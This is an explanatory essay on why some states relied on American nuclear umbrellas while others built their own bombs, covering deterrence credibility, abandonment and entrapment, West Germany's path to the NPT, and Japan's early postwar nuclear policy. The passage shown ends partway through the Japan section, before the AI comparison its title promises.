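# Why some states accepted nuclear umbrellas while others built their own nuclear weapons, and what this implies for offers of AI access

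## What a nuclear umbrella promises and why allies doubt it

A nuclear umbrella is a nuclear-armed state's promise to use nuclear weapons, if necessary, to defend an ally that has none. Strategists also call this extended nuclear deterrence, and they call the protecting state the patron. The United States made the first such promises in Western Europe early in the Cold War, when it had more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union but fewer soldiers on the continent. It later extended them to Japan, South Korea and Australia. West Germany, Japan and South Korea came to rely on the American promise. France, China and India each had a protector or sought one, but still paid heavily for an independent deterrent, meaning nuclear weapons that a state owns and can use without another state's consent. Governments now face a similar choice between using a stronger state's advanced AI on its terms and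 paying for their own.

The *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (Norwegian People's Aid, 2026) counts 33 states under a nuclear umbrella. Thirty-two rely on the United States and one, Belarus, relies on Russia. All but Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea are European. *Reducing the Role of Nuclear Weapons in Military Alliances* (Erästö, 2024) puts the number at 30 until 2022, after which Finland and Sweden joined NATO and Russia extended its protection to Belarus. *U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence* (Rühle, 2026) excludes Belarus because its government seems to have little say in the arrangement.

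The American umbrella covers invasion by conventional forces and attacks with chemical or biological weapons, as well as nuclear attack, because the United States has not ruled out using nuclear weapons first. The Biden administration considered reserving nuclear weapons for deterring nuclear attack but decided against it. Erästö notes that allies in Europe and Asia had reportedly lobbied against the change.

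The promise is also looser than many people assume. Rühle, who spent over 30 years on NATO's staff, describes it as a refusal to rule out a nuclear response. Luebkemeier (2025) calls it a commitment rather than a guarantee, because a state must put the defence of its own territory first. Most of the trouble between patrons and allies comes from this difference between a commitment and a guarantee.

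### Why a threat on an ally's behalf is harder to believe

In its simplest form, deterrence works when an attacker expects to lose more than it would gain:

*p* × *D* > *G*

Here *p* is the attacker's estimate of the probability that someone will retaliate, *D* is the damage retaliation would do, and *G* is what the attacker would gain if nobody retaliated.

For a state defending itself with its own weapons, *p* is high almost automatically. An attacker has to assume that a country under nuclear attack will fire back, since it has little left to protect by holding its fire. A patron, by contrast, has to decide while its own cities are still standing, and retaliating could lead to their destruction. The strategist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1966 that threats to defend the homeland are credible even when nobody voices them, while threats to defend anything abroad "have to be made credible" (quoted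 in Gasser 2025, *Toward a New Strategic Approach to U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence*).

In the early 1950s this mattered less, because the Soviet Union had little means of hitting American cities in return. Van Hooft (2026), in *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes*, dates the growth of European fears to the launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957, which showed that a Soviet rocket could carry a warhead to the United States. American weapons could still do as much damage to the Soviet Union as before, but an American president had become less likely to order their use to defend an ally across the ocean. Allies asked whether the United States would sacrifice New York for Hamburg, a version of the question that Anderson, Larsen and Holdorf (2013), in *Extended Deterrence and Allied Assurance*, associate with the French president Charles de Gaulle.

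A nuclear umbrella can deter an adversary even if the adversary thinks the United States probably won't retaliate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the adversary values an ally's territory at 10 units and that American retaliation would do it 500 units of damage. It will hold back as long as it puts the chance of retaliation above 2 percent, because 2 percent of 500 is 10. At 5 percent, the expected damage is 25 units, two and a half times the value of the territory.

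The ally cannot know how much the adversary values the prize, so it has to worry about the bad cases, such as a leader who wants the territory far more than anyone supposed, or one who thinks war is coming anyway and would rather start it. If the prize is worth 100 to such a leader, the chance of retaliation has to exceed 20 percent to deter an attack, so 5 percent is no longer enough. If it is worth 450, the chance has to exceed 90 percent. And if the attack comes, a 5 percent chance of retaliation means a 95 percent chance that the ally's protector will not retaliate.

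Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary from 1964 to 1970, reckoned that American retaliation needed only 5 percent credibility to deter the Russians but 95 percent to reassure the Europeans. These figures were not based on measurement, and Santoro and Glosserman (2016), in *Healey is Wrong*, object to people still citing a Cold War remark as a rule. But reassurance does require more credibility than deterrence, because an adversary only has to decide whether an attack is worth the risk, while an ally has to consider whether it would survive if the adversary misjudged that risk.

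The same numbers explain why a small arsenal can look better than a large borrowed one. Say the ally builds a force that could do only 100 units of damage, a fifth of what the Americans could do, but the adversary is 90 percent sure that the ally would use it. Expected damage is then 90, against 25 from the umbrella at 5 percent. The umbrella comes out ahead only when its credibility passes 18 percent. (All this assumes that the small force would survive a first strike, which is expensive to arrange.)

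The American analysts Jennifer Lind and Daryl Press argued in 2026 that it no longer makes sense for the United States to wage a major nuclear war for distant allies, whoever is president. Rühle replies that they ask the wrong question. He argues that the answer to whether a president would trade New York for London or Seoul is always no, and should be, and that the alliances have lasted because nobody ever defined the promise so categorically. His reply works well for the part of Healey's remark about deterring Russia, but poorly for the part about reassuring allies, because a government in Seoul or Warsaw wants to know what happens if ambiguity fails to deter an attack.

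### Abandonment and entrapment

Allies fear both abandonment and entrapment, and reducing the risk of one tends to increase the risk of the other. An ally is abandoned when its patron breaks its promise or withdraws its protection. A state is entrapped when it is drawn into a partner's war or policy against its own interest. *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka 2018) describes the dilemma from the patron's side: a firm commitment may embolden the ally to pick fights, while a weak one may frighten it into acting rashly or arming itself.

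Allies feel both fears as well, sometimes at once. During the Cold War, van Hooft writes, Europeans swung between the fear that the Americans would leave them and the fear that they would fight a nuclear war confined to Europe. Healey saw this when he and the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, set up a planning group to make NATO's defence ministers think about nuclear use. The European governments wanted near-certainty about the American threat, but Healey later told WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, that they would not agree to any use of nuclear weapons in practice, even nuclear land mines in mountain passes on the Soviet–Turkish border.

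Patrons sometimes withdraw protection. New Zealand had been a treaty ally of the United States since 1951. In 1984 it elected a government that had promised to keep nuclear weapons out of the country, and that government asked for an assurance that visiting American warships carried none. The US Navy never confirmed or denied whether its ships carried nuclear weapons. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced that its defence guarantees no longer applied to New Zealand, and Anderson and colleagues record that 26 years passed before New Zealand's naval vessels could officially visit American ports again.

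### From a promise to a trigger

Patrons have tried to make their promises believable by giving allies something more solid than words. The forms run roughly from the least ally control to the most:

1. A verbal or treaty promise. This leaves every decision with the patron. Joffe, in *A Single British Soldier*, points out that even the NATO treaty contains no automatic obligation to fight.
2. Stationed troops. What made the American pledge to Europe believable, in Joffe's account, was 300,000 soldiers in the path of an invasion, because an attack on the allies would have been an attack on Americans.
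3. Stationed warheads that only the patron's forces can use. The United States moved nuclear weapons forward to NATO territory from 1954. It took most of them home after the Cold War, as NDU Press (2024) recounts.
4. Dual-key weapons. The ally's forces carry the weapons, the patron keeps the warheads in custody, and both must consent to their use. NATO's nuclear sharing works this way: European aircraft and crews would deliver American bombs in wartime. Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Türkiye host the bombs.
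5. A jointly owned force, such as the Multilateral Force, a missile fleet that NATO governments discussed in the 1960s and never built.
6. Missiles supplied for national command, an offer that Britain took and France refused.

Troops seem to reassure allies more than their place on this list suggests. Lanoszka finds that allies judge the promise's credibility more by the patron's soldiers than by its short-range nuclear weapons on their soil. Soldiers can fight, and their presence is hard to dismiss. If the patron decides alone to withdraw many of them, an ally may therefore start seeking nuclear weapons even though the nuclear promise has not changed. Troops also reduce the risk of entrapment, because joint planning gives the patron some influence over what the ally's army does.

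A dual-key arrangement lets an ally veto the use of nuclear weapons based on its territory, which matters a good deal to a country afraid of becoming the battlefield. The ally still cannot use them without the American president's consent. The second key therefore protects the ally from one kind of entrapment but not from abandonment, which only national command of the weapons addresses directly.

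France's own recent offer falls well short of that. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron proposed holding nuclear talks with interested allies, including them in French nuclear exercises and occasionally sending French nuclear-capable aircraft to stay at their bases. The French president alone would still decide whether to use the weapons. Nine states had joined by late May, according to *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* (2026), a comment from the German foreign-policy institute SWP.

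### Hedging and the treaty bargain

Nuclear hedging is a middle course between relying on a patron and building a bomb. A hedging state keeps the materials, plants and skills that would shorten the time needed to build a bomb, but does not build one. The important plants enrich uranium or reprocess spent reactor fuel to extract plutonium. Both kinds have civilian uses, which makes hedging possible and hard to prove. Lanoszka's test is whether a state seeks these plants without proper inspections or international agreements, by which the Netherlands and Belgium do not count as hedging. Hedging gives an ally insurance and puts quiet pressure on the patron. Van Hooft expects more of it as confidence in the United States declines, because a rush to build a bomb would be difficult to hide.

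The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other 186 members give up nuclear weapons in the expectation that their neighbours will do the same, and they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, the treaty offers them access to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the five to work towards disarmament. The members' conference in spring 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, though SWP thinks the treaty is sturdier than that record suggests because nearly every government still wants few nuclear powers. The treaty also relies on the umbrella, since states next door to a nuclear power found it easier to sign when they had an American promise of protection. But it limits what a patron can offer, because the five promise not to hand over control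 of nuclear weapons or help others build them. China and Russia say that NATO's dual-key weapons already break these rules; NATO replies that the Americans keep control in peacetime.

### Why pay for what an ally provides?

Economic theory suggests that a protected state should be content to let its patron pay for defence. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) treats an alliance's defence as a public good, because it benefits every member and protecting one more costs little. The paper's example has two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Suppose that Big Atlantis would buy 100 units of defence on its own and Little Atlantis would buy 30. If they ally and keep buying as before, they have 130 units, and the last units are worth less to each country than they cost. Big Atlantis therefore cuts back until the total is 100. Little Atlantis would not pay for any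 units beyond 30, so it buys nothing and Big Atlantis buys all 100.

The result is weaker once the model allows for each country's budget, but the direction stays the same. The model also predicts that members will buy too little defence in total, because each stops buying when its own benefit from another unit equals the cost, ignoring the benefit to the others. NATO's figures for 1964 fitted the model reasonably well. The United States spent 9.0 percent of its national product on defence, Denmark 3.3 and Luxembourg 1.7, and across the 14 members the rank correlation between economic size and defence share was 0.49. Portugal was the striking exception, with the second-smallest economy and the second-highest share, 7.7 percent, at a time when it was fighting an independence movement in Angola. Olson and Zeckhauser's theory allows for this, because forces that also serve a purely national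 purpose give a government its own reason to pay for them.

Of the 30 or so states that have at least considered nuclear weapons since 1945, Lanoszka counts more than half as aligned with the United States. By the 1970s, five of the 14 NATO members other than the United States had at least considered them. This is surprising because nuclear protection seems ideal for free-riding, since a missile that deters an attack on Belgium also deters one on Denmark.

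The free-riding argument is weak where it assumes that the patron will defend its ally. Olson and Zeckhauser reason that a large ally cannot credibly threaten to leave a small one to the enemy, because the loss would strengthen the enemy. That holds for army divisions but is much less obvious for a nuclear strike that would provoke retaliation against the patron's own cities. An independent deterrent may then be a different good from the shared one. They mention in a footnote that supporters of the French nuclear force seemed to argue along these lines, reasoning that even a small force might inflict more damage on an attacker than conquering a small country was worth.

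But doubt alone can't explain why some allies built a bomb, because every ally had reason to doubt the umbrella and very few built one. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Will Everyone Get Nukes* counts France as the only one of 34 or 35 formal American allies to do so because it did not believe in the umbrella, though Lanoszka says Britain feared abandonment too. Lanoszka also observes that scholars who think alliances are credible have trouble explaining why so many allies looked into building a bomb, while those who think alliances are hollow have trouble explaining why so few went on to build one.

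## West Germany: protection combined with pressure

West German leaders doubted the American promise as much as any ally did, and spent 15 years avoiding a final renunciation of nuclear weapons. They also had more American protection than almost any other ally. *Article Review 50* (Miller 2016) calls it perhaps the strongest commitment the United States has ever made to an ally, with a treaty guarantee, hundreds of thousands of troops and nuclear weapons on German soil. West Germany signed the NPT in November 1969 and never built a bomb. Scholars disagree about whether the main reason was American reassurance, American threats or German politics.

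### What Adenauer renounced in 1954

In 1954 the Western powers agreed at conferences in London and Paris to restore West Germany's sovereignty, let it rearm and admit it to NATO. In return, as *The Long Shadow of the Past* recounts, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer had to renounce the development of nuclear weapons within the country. West Germany promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its own territory, but Adenauer did not promise to refuse weapons made elsewhere, to stay out of another country's weapons programme or to decline a share in a joint force. He also kept the right to build up a civilian nuclear industry.

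Adenauer treated even this limited promise as conditional. When President John F. Kennedy asked whether he still stood by it, Adenauer said that he did, but that it bound him legally only while "circumstances remain unchanged", a principle lawyers call *rebus sic stantibus*. He said that John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, had accepted this reading. According to Lanoszka, State Department officials who studied the claim in 1962 could not confirm it, and they thought the principle had a doubtful standing in international law. Kennedy told the British prime minister that Adenauer did not want a German bomb, but one of Kennedy's advisers later recalled that the president had private reservations about Germany's future.

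### The alarm of 1956 and the talks with France and Italy

President Dwight Eisenhower's defence policy, the New Look, relied on nuclear weapons to replace some of the soldiers that the United States found too expensive to keep abroad. West German leaders disliked it because they doubted that the Americans would answer a limited attack with massive nuclear strikes, and because they knew that Germany would be the battlefield if the Americans did. In 1955, the NATO exercise Carte Blanche simulated a nuclear war on the alliance's territory, with an estimated toll of more than five million West German casualties. Newspapers published the results, and the public was furious.

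Lanoszka argues that these fears pushed Adenauer towards a bomb only once he thought American troops were leaving. On 13 July 1956 the *New York Times* reported that Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted to cut the US Army by a third. Eisenhower's officials denied it, but Adenauer wrote to Dulles that Europe was "losing confidence in the reliability of the United States". That autumn he predicted in a letter that American troops would leave Germany, and perhaps all of Europe, within four years. In October he promoted Franz Josef Strauss, his minister for atomic affairs, to minister of defence.

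Adenauer misjudged the timing, but he was right about what the Americans wanted in the long run. *Stuck Onshore* (2024) describes how successive American governments hoped to build up France and West Germany until they could face the Soviet Union by themselves and the Americans could go home. Eisenhower agreed in principle that nuclear weapons justified some cuts in conventional forces, but he kept the divisions in Europe in 1956 partly because he thought withdrawing them would do unacceptable damage to Adenauer.

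Lanoszka dates West Germany's nuclear partnership with France and Italy to 1956. At a press conference in February 1957, Adenauer raised the possibility of producing nuclear weapons jointly with France on French territory, which would have complied with the letter of his 1954 promise. The three governments quietly began a joint project that December. American officials knew that something was going on but not how far it involved weapons. Adenauer did not intend the project to replace American protection, and soon after it started he asked the Americans, in coded terms, for their most modern and effective weapons.

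Charles de Gaulle ended the project in June 1958, shortly after he returned to power in France, without consulting his partners. West Germany's one known attempt to take part in building a bomb failed because France withdrew, before the Americans had applied much pressure. His decision also made a second attempt harder, because West Germany now had no obvious partner, and other governments would probably have detected and condemned a programme in West Germany itself.

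The troop reports explain Adenauer's behaviour in 1956 better than they explain the decision to go ahead with the joint project a year later. Lanoszka's best evidence that the reports were the cause is that West Germany's relations with the Soviet Union had been improving. The two countries had restored diplomatic relations in 1955, the Soviet Union had agreed to return the last German prisoners of war, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had been cutting his army. A growing Soviet threat therefore can't explain why Adenauer's interest rose in 1956. But the launch of Sputnik in October 1957, two months before the joint project began, gave Europeans a separate reason to doubt the American promise.

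### American warheads for German forces

Adenauer was also trying to get nuclear weapons from the Americans. Early in 1958 his government won parliamentary approval to buy aircraft and missiles that could deliver nuclear warheads. Strauss wanted the army equipped to fight either a conventional or a nuclear war. Under a NATO stockpile plan, the United States kept warheads in West Germany for these forces. The Americans retained legal custody under a dual-key arrangement, but Miller notes that German troops had physical access to the warheads. A large protest movement, *Kampf dem Atomtod* ("fight atomic death"), opposed the deployment of American nuclear forces on German soil.

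Under the arrangement, West German soldiers would take part in a nuclear war, but their government had hardly any say in how one would start or what the targets would be. In 1965 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, admitted to his West German counterpart that there was no rational plan for using the nuclear weapons based in Europe.

By then the Americans had a new strategy, flexible response, which called for meeting a conventional attack with conventional forces first. Although West Germany feared becoming a nuclear battlefield, Strauss objected that the Soviet Union would conclude it could seize some German territory without risking a nuclear reply. He also doubted that a war in Central Europe would stay conventional for long. West German leaders had already complained that the New Look would take away the troops. They wanted both the troops and the threat of nuclear retaliation,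 because each made the other more believable, and they now complained that flexible response would take away the nuclear threat.

### A jointly owned fleet with an American veto

The Multilateral Force was an American attempt to give West Germany a share in nuclear weapons without giving it any of its own. In the version American officials promoted from 1963, 25 surface ships would each have carried eight Polaris missiles. The participating governments would have jointly owned and paid for the fleet. Sailors from at least three countries would have served on every ship, so that no single government could order a ship home and keep the missiles. Nobody could have launched a missile without American consent.

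The shared fleet would have given West Germany part-ownership and a place in the planning, but no means of retaliating if an American president refused to. Kennedy suspected that the Germans might lose interest once they "realized how little they were getting for their money". They stayed interested, partly because they saw the fleet as a way to tie American nuclear weapons to Europe's defence. It was also hard for them to reject a shared force, since doing so might have suggested that they wanted a national one. West German ministers made some use of this suspicion, warning that nationalists might gain support at home without the fleet.

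Britain and France already had nuclear weapons and saw little reason to help with the fleet. Britain wanted to keep its own deterrent. De Gaulle at first thought German membership might be useful because it would keep West Germany from building its own nuclear force, but he later campaigned against the fleet because it would bind West Germany to the United States rather than to France. Smaller allies doubted that the fleet would add enough to existing defences to justify its cost. By the end, West Germany was the only real supporter of the fleet.

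Meanwhile the Soviet Union was making the fleet an obstacle to a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Early Soviet drafts had tolerated NATO's nuclear sharing. Władysław Gomułka, the Polish leader, objected that a joint fleet would make West Germany more powerful within NATO, and after Khrushchev's fall in October 1964 the Soviet leadership took up his objection. China tested its first nuclear weapon that month, which made such a treaty more urgent for the United States. A committee appointed by President Lyndon Johnson advised him in January 1965 to make stopping the spread of nuclear weapons a top priority and to seek Soviet help. The Americans quietly gave up on the fleet. Lanoszka concludes that they could not have both the fleet and the treaty.

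In place of the fleet, West Germany got the Nuclear Planning Group, a forum that McNamara and Denis Healey established for NATO's defence ministers. American officials called the fleet a "hardware" solution and the group a "software" one. It let allies without nuclear weapons see information about the alliance's nuclear forces and discuss how NATO might use them, but gave them no power to decide and no ownership of the forces. Lanoszka treats the outcome as a defeat for West Germany. At a meeting of its defence council in January 1968, the mood was "heavy and despondent", and Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger complained that the draft NPT endangered the country's long-term security. The group has lasted, though. *British–German Nuclear Cooperation*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, describes it as the place where NATO members still contribute to the alliance's nuclear planning.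 France does not take part.

### Why a German bomb was unusually dangerous

West Germany would have run greater risks than most states by building a bomb. It had been founded in 1949 from the western occupation zones of defeated Germany, and its neighbours remembered the war. Johnson told the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, in 1964 that if they left West Germany's nuclear status unresolved, some German teenager might become a "little Hitler" within a few years. Its allies' fears mattered because West Germany could not reunite with the East without foreign consent. The United States, Britain and France had kept legal rights over Berlin and over any final settlement for Germany as a whole, and the Soviet Union controlled East Germany.

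West Berlin was the easiest place for the Soviet Union to apply pressure because the city lay deep inside East Germany and its supply routes crossed East German territory. In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to withdraw their forces from the city, and he issued another ultimatum in 1961. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues, and Lanoszka agrees, that Khrushchev began the crisis because he feared that West Germany would get nuclear weapons. If they are right, West Germany's interest in nuclear weapons brought on Soviet pressure before the country had anything resembling a bomb.

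The Soviet Union also claimed a legal right to intervene under Articles 53 and 107 of the United Nations Charter, which exempted action against the enemy states of the Second World War from some of the Charter's limits. Soviet leaders repeated this claim in 1968, the year Warsaw Pact troops invaded neighbouring Czechoslovakia. American officials took the danger of war seriously. In February 1968 Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, told a West German envoy that a country that did not sign the treaty and built its own weapons would tear the alliance apart and then face a difficult period in which "you might well be destroyed".

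Rostow was describing the danger a state faces between starting a bomb programme and having weapons that could survive an attack. During those years, the state has given its enemies a reason to attack but can't yet retaliate, so they are most tempted to launch a preventive attack to stop it from acquiring a weapon. An ally can get through this period safely if its patron keeps protecting it. West Germany could not count on this, because the Americans opposed a German bomb and might have withdrawn their protection just when the programme made it most necessary.

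French and West German policies diverged. Badalassi and Gloriant note that France left NATO's integrated command in March 1966, while West Germany was deepening its strategic cooperation with the United States and Britain within NATO. The bomb gave the French a partly illusory sense of having regained full independence. The Germans had no bomb and their country remained divided, which reinforced their sense of dependence.

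### How West Germany came to sign the treaty

Many West German conservatives saw the NPT as a permanent mark of inferiority. *German Nuclear Independence from Washington?* (Payne, 2026) records Strauss's fear that the treaty would leave Germany "boxed in". Opponents of the treaty, including Adenauer, compared it to the Treaty of Versailles and called it a "superpower diktat". Officials from several parties also feared that international inspectors, some of them Soviet, would steal secrets from West Germany's civilian nuclear industry, which was one of the most advanced in the world.

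West German diplomats used the prospect of signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty to get changes to it. The United States and the Soviet Union let inspectors from Euratom, the European atomic energy body, carry out the international checks, and they limited the treaty to an initial 25 years instead of making it permanent at once. The United States also stated that the treaty would allow a future federal European state to have nuclear weapons if Britain or France belonged to it.

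These concessions were not enough while the conservatives governed with the Social Democrats. Strauss, by then finance minister, threatened to resign and bring down the coalition if the government signed. The September 1969 election removed this obstacle. Willy Brandt, the Social Democratic leader who had supported the treaty as foreign minister, became chancellor and signed it on 28 November. Signing helped him pursue better relations with the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, a policy known as *Ostpolitik*. The Soviet bloc had made West German acceptance of the treaty a condition for better relations, along with recognition of Poland's western border and an end to the policy of refusing relations with countries that recognised East Germany.

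Brandt renounced nuclear weapons but kept the country's civilian nuclear industry. The political scientist George Quester estimated in 1970 that within several years West German power stations could produce enough plutonium for 200 bombs a year. By 1976 the country had seven power reactors, 12 more under construction and eight on order. It also had enrichment and reprocessing plants. The industry worried even West Germany's allies. Bollfrass's *Strategic Gossip* recounts that in March 1969 senior French officials alarmed the British with warnings about secret West German reprocessing projects. The West German parliament did not ratify the treaty until 1975.

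### Did American threats stop the bomb?

Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that American protection alone would not have been enough to keep West Germany from seeking nuclear weapons. Allies in danger can never be sure of their patron's future intentions, so they will want a bomb as well as a guarantee. He counts 27 American clients during the Cold War, 12 of which explored or pursued nuclear weapons. He argues that to stop an ally, the patron has to threaten to abandon it if it continues and promise to keep protecting it if it stops. The threat works only if the ally depends heavily on the patron for its defence, as West Germany did.

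Lanoszka sees a contradiction in this. If fear of abandonment makes allies want nuclear weapons, why would a threat of abandonment make them stop? Gerzhoy's answer has to be that the threat is conditional. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ally thinks it has a 20 percent chance of being abandoned if it complies and a 90 percent chance if it builds a bomb. Building then raises the risk by 70 percentage points. If the ally thinks the patron is likely to leave anyway, and puts the chances at 80 and 90 percent, building raises the risk by only 10 points. A threat therefore needs to come with a believable promise to protect the ally if it complies, and anything that makes the patron look likely to leave regardless will weaken both. Korda (2018), in *The only choice is both choices*, reaches a similar view from the West German and South Korean cases and warns against relying on assurance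 or coercion alone.

The historical evidence for specific threats is thinner. Gerzhoy relies heavily on Rostow's warning of February 1968. Lanoszka replies that West German leaders had already decided against a bomb of their own and that Johnson had chosen patience and persuasion over harsh pressure. He adds that the envoy, Rainer Barzel, apparently left the threat out of his written report to Kiesinger. The treaty was eventually signed under Brandt, not Kiesinger, when Richard Nixon was the American president and mostly stood aside. One document from the time credits the "absence of pressure" with lowering German resistance.

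The United States found it awkward to threaten West Germany with abandonment, as a long quarrel over money shows. American forces there spent dollars that ended up in German reserves, and the foreign-exchange cost rose from $345 million in 1956 to $749 million in 1962. The Americans wanted West Germany to offset this by buying American weapons. McNamara denied making any threats, but he told his German counterpart that the United States could not bear the drain on its gold without these purchases, and both men understood that troops were at stake. The Germans agreed but paid late. In the first year of the 1964 agreement, they paid $267 million of the $1.14 billion due. Removing the troops would have exposed Western Europe and revived the fears of 1956. Lanoszka thinks a patron usually gets better leverage from an ally's economic and technological dependence than from threats about troops,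 but by the 1960s West Germany was too rich, and the dollar too weak, for this to work well.

Still, his own evidence shows that dependence on the Americans limited what West German leaders thought they could do. Kiesinger said in 1966 that his country could not reject a nonproliferation treaty. In 1968 Brandt's adviser Egon Bahr doubted that it could resist East and West together, and he worried most about straining relations with "our protector, the United States". Lanoszka accepts that this pressure was real but calls it diffuse and doesn't attribute it to particular American threats. Much of his disagreement with Gerzhoy is therefore about whether coercion requires someone to make a threat. West German leaders understood what losing American protection would mean without Rostow telling them, and Kiesinger had worked it out two years earlier.

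Miller admires Gerzhoy's study and thinks it explains why such a well-protected ally wanted a bomb at all, which reassurance theories cannot explain. But he raises two objections. The first is that Gerzhoy doesn't say what an ally needs to feel assured. Troops and consultation seem to be enough at the start of the article, but it later describes West German interest in nuclear weapons reviving after Johnson gave up the Multilateral Force, which suggests that a share in control mattered too. A patron trying to apply the theory would need to know how many troops are enough and what kind of consultation is needed.

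His second objection is that West German leaders should not have started a weapons program if they knew the Americans would force them to stop. Miller suggests that they may have hoped to keep it secret or wanted something to bargain with. He adds that the United States had no strong reputation for punishing would-be nuclear powers until the 1970s, so they may not have expected such pressure. The treaty negotiations fit the bargaining explanation well, since West Germany received concessions for giving up a bomb it had probably stopped trying to build. The secret project with France fits it less well, because a project gives little leverage if the other side doesn't know about it.

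### Germany's nuclear debate in 2026

Germany repeated its renunciation of nuclear weapons in the Two-Plus-Four Treaty of 1990, which settled the terms of reunification. The German Historical Institute says the renunciation was probably the most important condition for other countries to accept a united Germany. The 2026 debate is therefore mostly about getting nuclear protection from more than one country. As in 1956, the debate has intensified because Germans fear that American troops will leave.

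Germany has welcomed President Emmanuel Macron's offer to European partners. *Germany and nuclear deterrence* (2026), by the Warsaw research institute OSW, dates the start of a formal French-German dialogue on nuclear deterrence to August 2025. In a poll that November, 75 percent of Germans supported efforts to bring Germany under French nuclear protection. The two governments created a joint panel in March 2026, and Höller's *France, Germany create panel to advance shared nuclear deterrence plans* (2026) reported that it seemed to have the Trump administration's tacit backing. In July, Chancellor Friedrich Merz announced that German conventional forces would join a French nuclear exercise before the end of the year. According to the South China Morning Post's *France and Germany reach nuclear deal as Europe builds up defences* (2026), he said that earlier German leaders had refused such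 offers and that this cooperation would complement NATO's nuclear sharing, to which Germany remains committed.

Reports about Britain are more doubtful. In August, Barnes, Rothwell and Crisp reported in *Germany in talks to help fund Trident* (2026) that Germany was considering paying towards Britain's submarine-based nuclear missiles. Their source said that, because of wartime guilt, Germany preferred closer ties with the British and French forces to building its own bomb. The German government firmly rejected the report two days later (dpa-AFX, *Bundesregierung*, 2026).

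RUSI thinks German funding would be a bad idea even if the offer were real. Germany would reportedly not ask for any say over launching the missiles, but it would expect to be consulted about weapons it had helped pay for, and later German governments might cut the money. RUSI notes that concerns about national control also made Britain sceptical of the joint nuclear forces proposed in the 1960s. It would prefer Britain and Germany to plan together for the conventional missiles they are already developing, which have ranges of more than 2,000 kilometres and could hit important targets in Russia.

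*Funding Trident won't solve Germany's nuclear dilemma* (Hoyer, 2026) mentions that Germany could also contribute air-defence batteries to protect the British submarine bases. Hoyer writes that the British and French governments would keep full control of their weapons whatever Germany gave. The only nuclear weapons whose use Germany can veto are still the estimated 20 American bombs that German aircraft would carry in wartime.

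## Japan: protection accepted with a nuclear option kept open

Japan depended on American nuclear protection about as much as West Germany did, but its governments wanted far less of it to be visible. While Adenauer panicked in 1956 at a newspaper report that American soldiers might leave, Japanese leaders spent the late 1950s asking for the American soldiers in Japan to go. Japan signed the NPT in 1970, ratified it in 1976 and never built a bomb, though it kept the plants and materials that would help it build one.

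### Protection after the occupation

The United States occupied Japan after it surrendered in 1945. In Article 9 of its postwar constitution, Japan renounced war and armed forces with "war potential". A 1951 security treaty let American forces stay when the occupation ended the next year, but set no terms for their presence. The 1960 treaty that replaced it required the United States to consult Japan about the use of American bases and the storage of nuclear weapons. Neither treaty mentions nuclear protection, as Albessard (2026) points out in *Japan and Nuclear Weapons*, though both governments came to treat that protection as essential to the alliance.

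The arrangement suited the policy later called the Yoshida Doctrine, after Prime Minister Shigeru Yoshida, under which Japan would concentrate on economic growth and leave most of its defence to the Americans. It also suited Japan as an island, because the Soviet navy could not project much power against it until the 1970s and China struggled to threaten even Taiwan. American ships and aircraft were therefore useful, but many Japanese saw American soldiers as an army of occupation. In its draft of the new treaty, Japan proposed that the ground troops leave first and the air and naval forces within six years after that.

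Lanoszka concludes that in the 1950s the United States, rather than Japan, feared abandonment. American officials worried that Japan would drift into neutrality. One presidential adviser wanted the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to talk Nobusuke Kishi, soon to be prime minister, out of an "Alice-in-Wonderland" frame of mind about the Soviet threat. Kishi later negotiated the 1960 treaty, but violent demonstrations against it led him to resign and Eisenhower to cancel a state visit. For years afterward, both governments avoided arguing about the alliance in public.

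### The Lucky Dragon and the warheads on Okinawa

The atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed at least 200,000 people. American censors restricted discussion of the bombings during the occupation. Partly for that reason, Lanoszka dates the mass movement against nuclear weapons to March 1954, when an American thermonuclear test in the Pacific showered fallout on a Japanese tuna boat, the *Daigo Fukuryu Maru* or *Lucky Dragon*. American officials first tried to cover up the incident. By early 1955, about 32 million of Japan's 88 million people had signed a petition to ban nuclear weapons. A law passed that year limited Japan's use of nuclear energy to peaceful purposes.

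Politicians were less categorical. Kishi told a parliamentary committee in 1957 that he did not think the constitution prohibited nuclear weapons entirely, though he later added that he did not intend to acquire them or let American nuclear units into Japan.

The United States nevertheless kept nuclear weapons on Okinawa from 1954, and also put some on the small islands of Chichi-jima and Iwo-jima. It still administered all of these Japanese islands. Albessard explains that this arrangement let the Japanese government stay inside the American deterrence system without confronting a movement that opposed nuclear weapons on Japanese soil.

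### What Sato asked for and what he promised

China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964, during the Tokyo Olympics. Eisaku Sato, who became prime minister soon afterwards, held closed discussions about whether Japan should start a weapons programme. A report to the cabinet's research office that December recommended investing in rockets, satellites and nuclear power stations instead, which would give Japan the capacity to build a bomb later.

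On 12 January 1965 Sato told President Johnson that if the Chinese communists had nuclear weapons, the Japanese should have them too. He also assured Secretary of State Dean Rusk that Japan still opposed nuclear weapons. Johnson reaffirmed the nuclear guarantee in private. Sato said he could not report this at home because the public was too hostile to nuclear weapons, so the joint communiqué emphasised only each country's commitment to the other's security. By 1967 he was asking Johnson to repeat the pledge to defend Japan "against any form of attack".

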